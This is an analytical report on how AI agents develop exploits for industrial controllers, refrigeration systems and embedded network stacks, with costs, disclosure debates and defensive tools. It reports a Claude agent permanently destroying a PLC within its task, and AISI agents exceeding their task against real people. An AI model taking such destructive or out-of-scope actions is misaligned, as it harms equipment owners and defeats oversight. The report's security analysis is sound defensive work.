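| AI, with the expert helping throughout | 45 days | $36,000 | $4,822 | $40,822 |
| AI, with half a day of help per line | 4.5 days | $3,600 | $4,822 | $8,422 |

If the AI needs an expert's help the whole time, it only adds to the cost. If it needs half a day of help per line, the cost falls by more than three quarters and the job takes about one week of the expert's time instead of nine. The saving depends on how much expert time each further controller takes, and Forescout did not publish that figure even for the first one. The calculation also slightly overstates the saving, because an expert working alone would get faster after the first few controllers.

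It also leaves out hardware. Claude learned by crashing a real device, so an attacker working on nine product lines would need to buy at least nine controllers, and probably some spares. Trial and error on a waterworks' own controller would risk detection, because Forescout advises owners to watch for repeated crashes as a warning sign. An attacker who practised on a purchased controller first could develop an exploit that works on the first attempt.

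Forescout accepts that attackers have easier targets for now, such as the controllers without passwords that they found in July. But this exploit doesn't need a password, so a utility that responded to the July attacks by setting one but left its controller online would still be vulnerable. Network segmentation would help against both kinds of attack.

After the bridge demonstration, the company told organisations that such advanced attacks should probably not be a high priority. It has accordingly changed its advice and now tells them not to dismiss a vulnerability just because it looks hard to exploit. The new advice is sensible for a controller with a known flaw and no update, but a small waterworks with a controller exposed to the internet should disconnect it regardless of what AI can do.

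### Newer models than the ones Forescout used

Forescout's forecast depends on models needing less help over time, and there is good evidence that they do. In 2025 the company tested 50 models, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. The few that succeeded needed a researcher to guide them. In its 2026 tests, four of eight models wrote a simple exploit on their own, and two of them, Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, also wrote a harder one. These were practice exercises with source code, which explains why Opus 4.6 did well on them but struggled with the WAGO firmware.

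Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on security tasks that include reverse engineering. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two newer models exceeded that trend. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours.

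AI models have continued to improve since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. It also reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The public cannot do this, but AI companies give some vetted researchers fewer restrictions.

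Breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding out why an old controller keeps crashing, so these results don't show exactly how a newer model would do on the 750-831, though it would very probably need less help. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026), the closest published comparison, also suggests this, as it describes a quicker and cheaper result on refrigeration controllers. Forescout's figures are best read as what the work cost with models that were already behind the leaders when the company published its results.

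### When an authorised agent breaks the equipment

After the exploit worked, the researchers asked Claude to extend it into a tool for lasting remote control of the PLC. Claude wrote and tested a series of more complex programs, and one of them permanently disabled the controller.

The experiment failed, and the researchers needed a new controller. The same outcome might have suited an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption. Forescout, however, draws attention to people who are entitled to use an agent on their own equipment. It considers an authorised agent that takes a wrong action on a physical system a more immediate risk than one that decides by itself to attack a controller.

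Suppose the waterworks in Southby asks an agent to check whether its pump controller has a known flaw. The agent reads the firmware, thinks it has found the flaw and tests its idea on the controller that runs the pump. If the test goes wrong as it did at Forescout, the town loses its controller without an attack. Staff would have to run the pump by hand until they found a replacement, which may take a while for a discontinued model, and then they would need a good backup of the control program. Segmentation would not have helped, because the waterworks itself gave the agent access.

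Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI agents met every objective in eight industrial scenarios, which the American contractor Booz Allen tested in an isolated laboratory. The agents moved physical equipment within minutes, too quickly for a supervisor who checks in every half hour to notice.

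In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own security tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. Those measures address agents that go beyond their task. Claude was acting within its task when it destroyed the PLC, so a rule against exceeding instructions would not have prevented the damage.

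The simplest protection is to keep the agent away from working equipment. An agent can study a copy of the firmware without endangering the pump, and it can test its ideas on a spare controller or a simulation. Forescout recommends that people check an AI's output and make the safety-critical decisions, but warns that defenders who approve every action by hand may be too slow against automated attacks. It suggests deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone, and making sure that people can reverse them. By that standard, an agent could usually block a suspicious connection on its own, but it could not write untested code to the only controller in a pump station.

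## Reproducing known flaws: the Danfoss refrigeration controllers

Early on Monday 12 October 2026, attackers took control of the refrigeration in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and made it heat the food. The next day Claroty, an industrial security company, reported that an AI agent had reproduced three known flaws in a controller made by Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer at the centre of the attack. This took about 28 minutes and cost about $6. Nobody has shown that the attackers used those flaws, or any AI. But most of the controllers they hit were unsupported or behind on updates, and published flaws in such equipment remain useful to attackers for years.

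### The attack on French supermarkets

A refrigeration controller reads temperatures and switches cooling on and off, much as a PLC does with a pump. It also periodically runs a defrost cycle, which warms the cooling coils to melt the ice on them. The attackers started this cycle remotely and kept it running. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), and stores had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The Intermarché chain put its losses at "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d'Intermarché*, reports losses of tens of thousands of euros at one store in the town of Haguenau and more than €200,000 at another.

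Danfoss said that most of the affected units were legacy products or current ones with outdated firmware, according to *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026). It had phased out one of the models in 2016 and declared another end-of-life in 2021, so neither receives updates any more. The third, the AK-SM 800A, is still on sale, and Danfoss said it had long advised customers to keep such systems up to date. Intermarché's parent company, however, said that Danfoss managed the affected systems and should file the criminal complaint, according to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026). It is unclear from these statements who was supposed to install the updates.

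On 9 November France blamed Iran for the attack. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said that investigators had found Farsi words in traces the attackers left and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, and her office is seeking international arrest warrants. The French cybersecurity agency attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Revolutionary Guards. Poireault (2026), in *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*, adds that the methods matched the unit's earlier campaigns. The French authorities also link the unit to CyberAv3ngers, the name used in the 2023 attacks on Unitronics devices. Attackers can fake words and addresses, so the match in methods is probably stronger evidence, though outsiders can't easily check it.

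The trouble continued into November. ABC News reports that supermarkets in Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg, Ireland and Estonia had problems with fridges and freezers, apparently because of cyberattacks, and that somebody tried to overheat several French blood banks but did no damage. France has not attributed the blood bank attack to anyone.

How the attackers got in is less clear. Zaltzman, the Claroty researcher who described the AI experiment, wrote on 13 October that the route was unconfirmed, and the November findings that ABC News and Poireault report don't include it. CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), the French government's alert on the day of the attack, mentions numerous compromised controllers but no particular flaw. It tells owners to disconnect the controllers or filter access to them.

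*Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, an article on a French technology site, reports that more than 1,300 control dashboards had been open to the public for months and that 85% of them ran outdated software with known flaws. More than half of the world's exposed dashboards were in France.

LeMagIT's *Coup de chaud sur la chaîne du froid* (2026) reports that equipment from at least one other maker, Dixell, also seemed to be affected, so a single Danfoss flaw may not explain the whole French attack. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) records that on 5 November five American agencies warned about attacks on refrigeration worldwide. The agencies listed login bypasses, injected code and weak configurations as ways in, but named no manufacturer. If the French attackers used weak configurations, their attack would resemble the one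 in Minnesota, while login bypasses or injected code would fit the flaws that Claroty had already published.

### What the agent did in 28 minutes

Claroty had found its three flaws in the AK-SM 800A well before the attack. CISA published an advisory about them in 2025, and Danfoss fixed them in a new firmware version. *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* (Zaltzman, 2026), published on 9 August 2026, nine weeks before the attack, describes the flaws in detail and reports 2,765 exposed devices.

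After the attack, Claroty wanted to know how quickly and cheaply an AI coding agent could reproduce the same flaws. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the public CVE identifiers, the general type of each flaw, the firmware and some analysis tools, but none of Claroty's research. Danfoss offered the firmware unencrypted on its public website and didn't require registration to download it.

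The agent reproduced two of the flaws. It misunderstood the third, which bypasses the controller's login, and confidently pursued the wrong approach. A researcher noticed, redirected it and gave it a better tool for reading the controller's main program. The agent then reproduced the third flaw and combined it with one of the others to take full control of a controller in the laboratory.

Zaltzman acknowledges that the researcher "remained essential", which may be an understatement, because Claroty's team had discovered the flaw and knew what a correct answer looked like. Somebody without that knowledge would have seen the exploit fail in testing, but might not have known where to look next. An experienced outsider would probably have found the answer a few hours later, while a beginner might have given up or carried on with a login bypass that never worked. The $6 is therefore what one reported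 run cost a team that already had the answer.

### Why the WAGO exploit cost ninety times as much

Forescout's researchers paid $535.74 to adapt their exploit to a second WAGO controller, about 89 times what Claroty paid.

| | Danfoss | WAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Public CVE entries and firmware | A working exploit for a related model, and firmware |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, after Sonnet 4.6 had failed |
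| Time | About 28 minutes | 8 hours 32 minutes |
| Cost of model use | About $6 | $535.74 |
| Work covered | First analysis to working exploit | Last stage only |
| Human help | A redirection and a better tool | Guidance on the flaw and the code |

The WAGO work took about 18 times as long, and each minute cost about five times as much. Opus is a more expensive model than Sonnet, and a longer session gives the model more to reread at each step.

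The two cases involved different equipment and different types of flaw. Progress in AI doesn't explain the gap between them, because Claroty got the cheap result with the weaker model, which had failed on the WAGO controller, and with less starting material.

The Danfoss flaws are in the controller's web interface, which uses some of the same software as ordinary websites. Models have been trained on a lot of similar code. An attacker exploits such a flaw by sending a request that the controller should refuse but doesn't. A web server usually replies even to a bad request, so Claroty's agent probably got more information from each failure than Forescout's did from a crashed controller.

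The real gap is probably wider than ninety, because Forescout's figure covers only the last stage. Together, the two results suggest that the type of flaw roughly indicates how soon an exploit will appear. An owner who reads about a flaw in a controller's web interface should assume that a capable attacker could have a working exploit the same day.

### From disclosure to a working exploit

Claroty measured how much work it takes to turn a public notice of a flaw into a working reproduction. The agent knew from the start which product to look at, how many flaws it had and roughly what type each one was. Discovering new flaws is a different task, because the searcher knows none of this and, after finding nothing, can't tell whether the firmware is sound or the search was poor.

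Owners have longer than 28 minutes before an attack, because an attacker also has to notice the advisory, buy a device to practise on and choose targets. Attackers were already doing all this very fast with popular office software. In July 2025 they were getting around Microsoft's first fix for a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, days after Microsoft released it. Cert-IST, a French security-response team, says the fix, the attack and the second fix took less than ten days in total.

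Obscure industrial equipment has had more time, partly because few people took the trouble to learn it. Zaltzman suggests that this window "may be shrinking". The hedge is appropriate because Claroty did not time anyone doing the same job without AI. He also points to Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, as a sign that these abilities are spreading beyond the strongest commercial systems. Sonnet 4.6 was itself well behind the leading models by October.

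### Owners who update once a year

Suppose a manufacturer announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day, and each owner installs updates on a fixed schedule. The table compares how long, on average, an owner's controller stays unpatched while attackers have a working exploit. The three-month figure for work done by hand is invented.

| Owner's schedule | Exploit takes three months | Exploit takes one day |
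|---|---|---|
| Updates every month | No time at risk | About 2 weeks |
| Updates every year | 3.4 months | 6 months |
| Never updates | From the fourth month onwards | From the second day onwards |

If attackers take three months to develop an exploit, a quarter of the owners who update yearly will install the fix before they can be attacked. With the faster exploit, hardly any will. Owners who update monthly lose the most in relative terms, because they used to be safe and are now exposed for a time after each fix is released. For owners who never update, including everyone with a discontinued Danfoss model, a three-month delay matters little over a 15-year service life.

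Danfoss's advisory is numbered 2025-08, which suggests that the fix was available by August 2025. If so, yearly updates would have been just enough to give an owner of an AK-SM 800A the fix before October 2026, though it might not have stopped the attack, whose route is unknown. An owner who updated each July would still have spent about eleven months with a flaw that anybody could look up.

Monthly updates are unrealistic for many sites because they require testing and outages. But an owner can keep the yearly schedule for routine updates and respond to a serious notice about an exposed device by closing off access that day, then installing the fix when the schedule allows. Closing off access makes work harder for technicians, who use the web interface to solve problems without driving to every shop. CERT-FR accepts that some owners can't do without remote access and suggests that, as a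 temporary measure, they allow connections only from trusted addresses.

### How much manufacturers should publish

The experiment weakens the idea that a manufacturer can protect customers by keeping its notices brief. To reproduce two of the three flaws, the agent needed little more than the CVE entries and the firmware. A notice can hardly leave out the product, the affected versions or the type of flaw, because owners need these details to judge how urgent the flaw is.

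The third flaw supports more caution, because the agent went wrong and needed a hint that a detailed public write-up could give to anyone. Holding back the technical details for some months after a fix would still slow down less skilled attackers. Claroty seems to have waited about a year after Danfoss's advisory, which is longer than is usual for office software, but many controllers were still out of date.

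The first argument for disclosing flaws is that manufacturers fix them. Danfoss and another manufacturer, Copeland, released corrected firmware after Claroty told them about flaws, according to Climate Control News' *Firmware issued to secure controllers* (2026). Private reporting might have been enough to produce the fixes, but public disclosure also gives owners a reason to install them. Nor does secrecy keep attackers away. On 13 November Johnson (2026), in *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*, described 14 flaws that the security company VulnCheck had disclosed in Copeland's Dixell controllers, at least two of which attackers were already exploiting. If the attackers had found those two on their own, secrecy would only have kept the owners from learning about them.

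Disclosure is hardest to defend when no fix exists. A discontinued controller may never get one, so a notice helps attackers and gives the owner only a warning. The warning is still worth having if it persuades the owner to take the controller offline. *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix* (Hale, 2026) reports that CISA publicised a new flaw in the AK-SM 8xxA family early in December, while Danfoss was still working on the fix. Publishing that early would have been easier to justify when attackers needed weeks of expert work to exploit a short notice. But attackers had targeted this family only two months before, and without the notice owners would have had less reason to hurry.

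Openly available firmware raises a similar problem, because an attacker can download it without buying a device and compare the old and new versions to see what the manufacturer fixed. A manufacturer could require registration or encrypt the files, but a determined attacker needs only one customer's login or one second-hand controller to get a copy. These measures would also add a step for every shop and service contractor that needs the update, and would make the firmware harder to check for independent researchers like those who found the Danfoss flaws.

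Danfoss has more reason to keep its firmware publicly downloadable than to restrict it. So many of its customers were running old versions that making updates harder to get would probably do more harm than the download page does. The argument is weaker for a manufacturer that installs updates itself and can reach every device, because its customers don't need the files.

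## Searching shared network software for flaws: the Forescout study

Claroty's agent started with a list of three flaws in the Danfoss controller. Finding unlisted flaws is harder, and in November 2026 Forescout published a test of how well AI does it. Its researchers used Claude models to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the network software built into many devices. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, and paid between about $1,200 and $2,300 for the models. The company's main comparison, 90 hours of work instead of nine months, overstates the AI's advantage. The search was still cheap, but fixing the affected equipment will take far longer than finding the flaws did.

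### How one stack reaches many makers

A company that makes pump controllers has little reason to write its own TCP/IP stack, because ready-made ones exist and often come with the operating system it chooses for its controller. *To C or not to C*, a presentation by the Dutch software company Tweede golf, lists some of these pairings. HCC Embedded's NicheStack is part of an operating system from another company, SEGGER. A small stack called uIP is part of at least two operating systems.

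Dos Santos and Menashe showed in *Automated 0-day Discovery in 2021* that NicheStack's owner offered it in many forms and through many distributors, and that it ended up in products from many makers. A maker that gets its network code through resellers may not know whose code it is shipping.

Fixes have to pass through the same companies. Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the stack inside Northby's pump controller. The stack's owner corrects the code, the operating system company includes the correction in its next release, and the controller's maker builds that release into new firmware and tests it. If each company takes three months and the waterworks installs updates once a year, the fix reaches the pump station an average of 15 months after the discovery. If the stack's owner announces the flaw when it releases its own fix, attackers know about it for the last 12 of those months.

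Some stack developers correct a flaw without giving it a CVE number, so companies further down the supply chain don't learn that they need the new version. Such flaws are more likely to be found again when searching takes less effort, and SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project* quotes Forescout's warning that they "tend to be rediscovered again and again".

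Even well-funded makers of modern equipment face the same delay. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that one of its internal models found in EDK II, the open-source code underlying most server firmware. Anthropic helped patch the code but warned on 30 November that the fix could take months to reach machines. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's AI found the same flaw independently. This suggests that an attacker with a comparable model could have found it too.

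A company that finds flaws in its own product can get fixes to users in far fewer steps. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that an AI system helped the company's researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login software, four of them critical. Microsoft develops this software and sends updates directly to its customers' computers, so no other maker has to act first.

### Project Memoria, the human baseline

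Forescout compares its AI search with Project Memoria, which it ran with several partners in 2020 and 2021. Over 18 months, the researchers examined 15 stacks, including Nucleus, which the WAGO controllers use. They reported 97 flaws in 14 of the stacks and estimated that about three billion devices were vulnerable. Printers, internet phones and industrial controllers were among the most common types of vulnerable device.

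Forescout's *Project Memoria* page lists 33 flaws in the project's first study, nine each in the February and April 2021 studies, and 14 in the August 2021 study. *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities*, by dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, reports that the first study found no flaws in three of the stacks. By the end of the project, only one stack, lwIP, still had no reported flaw. The other two had flaws that the first study missed and the researchers found later, when they looked for different kinds of mistake.

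Forescout told stack developers about one batch of flaws in October 2020, and by February 2021 most had issued patches or advice, according to ITPro's *Multiple TCP/IP stack flaws could leave millions of devices open to attack*. One team was still working on a fix, and the developers of uIP had not replied.

The device makers did much worse. SecurityWeek reports that Forescout identified 422 whose products might contain the flaws, but only 81 published any advisory. Thirty-six confirmed that they were affected, and ten of those said they would not provide patches. By Forescout's count, 5.5% of the 422, or about 23, had patched.

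That percentage may make the response look worse than it was, because some of the 422 companies probably had no vulnerable products. Among the 36 that confirmed a problem, nearly two thirds issued a patch. But 341 companies published nothing, so their customers couldn't tell whether their devices needed a fix.

### From 362 findings to 99 flaws

The 2026 search combined ordinary security tools with Claude. Code scanners first marked suspicious passages, and AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and use each one. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers guided it when needed. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation.

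| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| After removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed flaws | 99 |
| Previously unknown | 66 |
| Previously unknown and rated high or critical | About 34 |

Testing and review eliminated 213 of the 312 candidates, or around two thirds. Validation took an average of 15 minutes per candidate, which is quick for this kind of work, but a finder who skips it leaves the job to the software's developers. In ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*, Forescout's Daniel dos Santos says that makers already have to sort real flaws from a growing number of mistaken AI reports.

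Confirming a flaw is also easier than exploiting it on a particular controller, as the WAGO experiment showed.

Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three product lines, APOGEE, Desigo and TALON. Other makers were still investigating in mid-November.

Forescout describes the models as generally available and the budget as affordable for attackers. In 2026, the company announced that Anthropic had accepted it into a programme for vetted security researchers. If the study relied on that access, an ordinary customer might get weaker results from the same models.

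### What each flaw cost

*AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives the lowest published cost, $2.58 per finding. That figure is the $935 cost of automated code inspection divided by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and mistakes. It excludes model costs during testing.

The total cost per real flaw is a more useful figure. The table adds expert time at an assumed $100 an hour, the same rate as the $800 day in the WAGO calculation.

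| What the total includes | Total | Per confirmed flaw | Per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated inspection only | $935 | $9 | $14 |
| All model use | $1,200–2,300 | $12–23 | $18–35 |
| All model use and 80 hours of expert time | $9,200–10,300 | $93–104 | $139–156 |

On these assumptions, people account for about four fifths of the cost or more. That share may be too high, since the 80 hours could include time when tests ran unattended. But the experts would still cost more than the models if they worked only 24 of those hours.

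A free model would save Forescout at most $2,300. If every candidate took the same time to check, experts spent about 55 hours, or $5,500 of pay, on the 213 that failed. A model that made fewer mistakes would therefore be worth more than a cheaper one.

Sugue reports that analysing binaries cost about six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long, which is unsurprising because compilers discard much of the information in source code. Forescout's $935 already includes some binaries, so analysing all ten stacks as binaries would have cost less than six times that amount, or under $5,610. Keeping source code secret therefore adds at most a few thousand dollars to the model bill for a search of this size. The attacker also has to obtain the firmware and check the results, and both may be harder without the source code.

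### Ninety hours against nine months

Pogorelec says Project Memoria spent nine of its 18 months on manual code analysis. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, instead describes the nine months as the researchers' estimate of how long the new work would have taken without AI.

If Pogorelec is right, Memoria covered 14 stacks and the new study covered ten, so the comparison needs adjusting for size. Nine months for 14 stacks is about six and a half months for ten. One person working 40 hours a week would work roughly 1,100 hours in that time, so the AI search, at 90 hours, was about 12 times as fast. Memoria had several researchers, and if more than one worked full-time on the code, the saving in labour was larger than that. Comparing 90 hours with every hour in nine calendar months, without adjusting for size, gives a factor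 of 73.

The 90 hours also exclude the time the researchers spent building the system, which involved writing scanning rules, preparing places to run the software and refining the agents' instructions. How long this took is not public. If it took 400 hours, a figure invented for illustration, the first search would take 490 hours in total and be only about twice as fast as the manual one. After ten searches of the same size, the total would be 1,300 hours, compared with about 11,000 for manual searches, making the system more than eight times as fast. The gain is therefore greatest for someone who plans to search a lot of software.

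Others may not need to build everything themselves. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how an independent researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 with open-source tools to find an unknown flaw in widely used media software, again with some human guidance during validation. The researcher then moved on to models from other companies and credits much of the ability to find flaws to the workflow around the model. If that is right, each published workflow makes it easier for others, including attackers, to start.

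Forescout's researchers used records of past investigations to write the 32 scanning rules, so the search relied on some of Memoria's labour that the 90 hours don't include. They had also studied seven of the ten stacks before. That familiarity must have helped, but the earlier work also made the test harder, because people had already found many of the easier flaws. The Memoria team, whose work served as the baseline, used some automated tools, so the gain over people working entirely by hand would be greater.

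The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two searches found different things. Sugue reports that the AI system rediscovered only 40% of the flaws already known in these stacks, so it did not do nine months of human work in 90 hours. It also found 66 flaws that people had missed.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the known flaws are the marked fish. If the system found 40% of them, it may have found about 40% of all the flaws, so its 99 would imply a total of nearly 250. The 33 flaws it rediscovered would be 40% of about 82 known flaws. Adding the 66 new ones gives about 148, which would leave roughly 100 undiscovered.

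This method assumes that known and unknown flaws are equally easy for the system to find, but the known ones were probably easier because the scanning rules came partly from them. If so, the system found less than 40% of the unknown flaws, and the true total is higher than the estimate. The estimate is crude, but it gives owners a good reason not to treat a stack as safe once its maker has fixed everything in the report. An attacker who runs a similar search may find flaws that Forescout missed.

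### When nobody is left to fix it

An existing fix can fail to reach a controller. If the controller's maker has discontinued the model or gone out of business, nobody will build the corrected stack into new firmware. The owner can't normally install the corrected stack separately, because the stack is compiled together with the rest of the firmware.

The chain can also break earlier, when the developers of a stack have stopped work on it. A controller maker with a copy of the source code can still correct the flaw itself, but it needs a programmer who understands code that another company may have written 20 years ago. Other makers that use the stack have to repeat the work.

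Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to makers and maintainers. It has not said publicly why it left out the other 12. One possible explanation is that they are in an abandoned stack, which may have no one left to notify.

Whether to disclose a flaw is harder to judge for a shared stack than for a single Danfoss controller. Suppose two makers use the same stack but only one still supports its product. After a public notice, that maker's customers can install a fix, while the other's learn only that their equipment is vulnerable. Keeping quiet would leave both groups exposed to anyone who runs the same search. Publishing is probably still right in most cases, but it helps some owners and puts others at greater risk.

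Forescout advises isolating unsupported devices in tightly controlled parts of the network and switching off services they don't need. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, told Sugue that "containing risk, rather than patching, must be the priority". That view suits Forescout's business, but the silence of the 341 makers in Project Memoria supports it.

Forescout tells buyers of new equipment to demand a stated support period and a list of the software components in each product. Such a list would let Northby's waterworks check within minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects its pumps. The European Union is making support periods legally required for many products, but if a manufacturer no longer exists, neither a law nor a purchasing contract can make it provide a patch.

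### Whether more discovered flaws mean more attacks

So far, attackers have shown no special interest in flaws found with AI's help. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 such vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in that period, CyberScoop reports. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that the data did not support fears of a wave of attacks.

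This might continue, partly because attackers need only a few flaws that suit their purposes, and those who locked Minnesota's operators out of their controllers needed none. Many findings also never become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and developers early access to a powerful model, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVEs. Some of the rest may be duplicates or still waiting for a fix.

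But even at a steady rate, attackers exploit more flaws if the total number of flaws rises. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. At a rate of 1.3%, attackers would exploit 13 flaws in a month with 1,000 disclosures and 26 in a month with 2,000. VulnCheck compared AI-discovered flaws with others from the same six months, so its result does not show whether the total rose. Markovic also reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code on a device remotely, which is the kind of flaw most useful for an attack.

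The count ended in June, so a flaw published that month had only a few weeks to show up in it, and the attacks on water systems and supermarket refrigeration came later. The count also covers only exploitation that somebody noticed. A small waterworks may lack the software that offices often have to watch for intruders, so its staff may notice only that a pump has stopped.

The refrigeration controllers look worse than VulnCheck's average, with attackers already exploiting at least two of VulnCheck's 14 Dixell flaws, or about 14%. Johnson adds that decoy devices were receiving large numbers of attacks and probes. Fourteen flaws in equipment that had just been in the news are a poor sample, but they show how quickly attackers can target a neglected product once it interests them.

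Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* takes a position between the two. The company, which sells information about cyber threats, argues that AI has enlarged the backlog of flaws and shortened the time available to fix them, but has not changed the basic job of deciding which to fix first. It expects the risk to grow for organisations that update slowly or run legacy software, and most plants with old controllers do both.

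Anthropic expects powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, though attackers may gain first. It reasons that developers will use the models to correct mistakes before releasing new code. That is plausible for new products, but a controller installed in 2005 already contains flawed code, and its owner will benefit from better code only after replacing it.

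## Defensive tools that read and patch firmware without source code

An owner who can't replace an old controller might still be able to find and fix the flaws in its firmware, even if the manufacturer has lost the source code or closed down. Universities and American government programmes have built tools that find real flaws, and several can also produce a working fix. But researchers have tested them mostly on home routers, truck engines and desktop programs. A fix is also of little use if the controller rejects it or the plant can't stop to install it.

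### Searching router firmware with FirmHive

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FirmHive, a research tool in which many AI agents share the work of searching one device's firmware. This helps because a router's firmware can contain thousands of files, and a single agent tends to forget what it found in the early ones. The researchers tested FirmHive on 49 firmware images (complete copies of a device's firmware) from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda. Each image took 2.3 hours on average.

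FirmHive raised 1,802 alerts. Two older academic tools that don't use language models, Mango and SaTC, raised 1,109 and 644 on the same firmware. An alert is only a suspected flaw, so the researchers checked a random sample by hand. Of 200 alerts that FirmHive had accepted as real, they confirmed 142, or 71%, and rejected 42. They don't account for the other 16. They also checked 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed as false and found that 26 were real.

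The researchers confirmed these flaws by examining the firmware, which is weaker evidence than a working attack on the device. They also counted flaws that only someone with a valid login could exploit, so an attacker without one may be unable to exploit some of the 142.

### Why more alerts are not more confirmed flaws

FirmHive did better than Mango on accuracy as well as quantity. Zhang and colleagues put Mango's accuracy at 48%, which implies about 530 real flaws, compared with about 1,280 for FirmHive. However, a smaller test on ten images shows that the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of flaws. The researchers ran FirmHive with four models, all now well behind the leading ones. The last two columns below come from multiplying their figures.

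| Model | Alerts | Share confirmed | Likely real | Likely false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 385 | 68.5% | 264 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 345 | 69.1% | 238 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 333 | 70.1% | 233 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 312 | 73.0% | 228 | 84 |

GPT-4o raised 73 more alerts than Claude, but only about 36 of the extra alerts were likely to be real. A tool can always raise more alerts by accepting weaker evidence, but someone then has to check them.

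Defenders do most of the work of checking alerts. At 15 minutes per alert, the time taken in Forescout's study of network software, checking all 1,802 would take about 450 hours, including 130 hours on false alarms. Firmware would probably take longer because it is harder to run. An attacker who needs only one flaw could expect to find it after checking one or two alerts.

The dismissed alerts are also a bigger problem for defenders. Zhang and colleagues accept missing some real flaws in return for a more accurate list. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants flaws to report, but a waterworks can't conclude from a short list that its equipment is safe.

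### Working out what a PLC program does

After an attack, investigators also need to know what program the controller is running. During the spring attacks on American utilities, for example, the FBI found a replacement program. Attackers seldom leave their source code behind, so the binary on the controller may be the only evidence of what they changed.

PLC makers use their own compilers and file formats, whereas routers mostly run Linux, which analysts know well. *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (Achamyeleh, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLC-BEAD, a collection for building and testing tools for these PLC formats. It contains 729 control programs (not firmware) and the 2,431 binaries that four compilers produced from them. Each program has one of 22 labels for its purpose, such as "network" or "time and date". The researchers also trained a model, PLCEmbed, to identify the compiler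 and the purpose from the binary alone.

Jia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *PLC-BinX*, built a newer tool and tested it and the earlier one on the same collection. In the original test, binaries of the same program from different compilers could appear in both the training set and the test set. Jia and colleagues used a stricter split that kept all versions of a program together, so each tool was tested only on programs it had not seen in training.

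| Tool and test | Compiler correct | Purpose correct |
|---|---|---|
| PLCEmbed, original test | 93% | 42% |
| PLCEmbed, stricter test | 92% | 12% |
| PLC-BinX, stricter test | 100% | 49% |

PLCEmbed scored 12%, slightly less than the 13% a tool would have scored by always answering "time and date", the most common label. On the F1 measure, which also accounts for wrong guesses, PLCEmbed scored 4.9% and PLC-BinX scored 49.2%.

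The large gap between the two tasks comes from how compilers work. On average, a compiled PLC program contains only two or three functions of the engineer's logic, along with 400 to 1,200 that the compiler and its supporting software add. The compiler therefore leaves traces throughout the binary, while only a tiny part of it reflects the program's purpose. PLC-BinX separates the engineer's functions from the added ones before analysing them, which probably explains much of its advantage.

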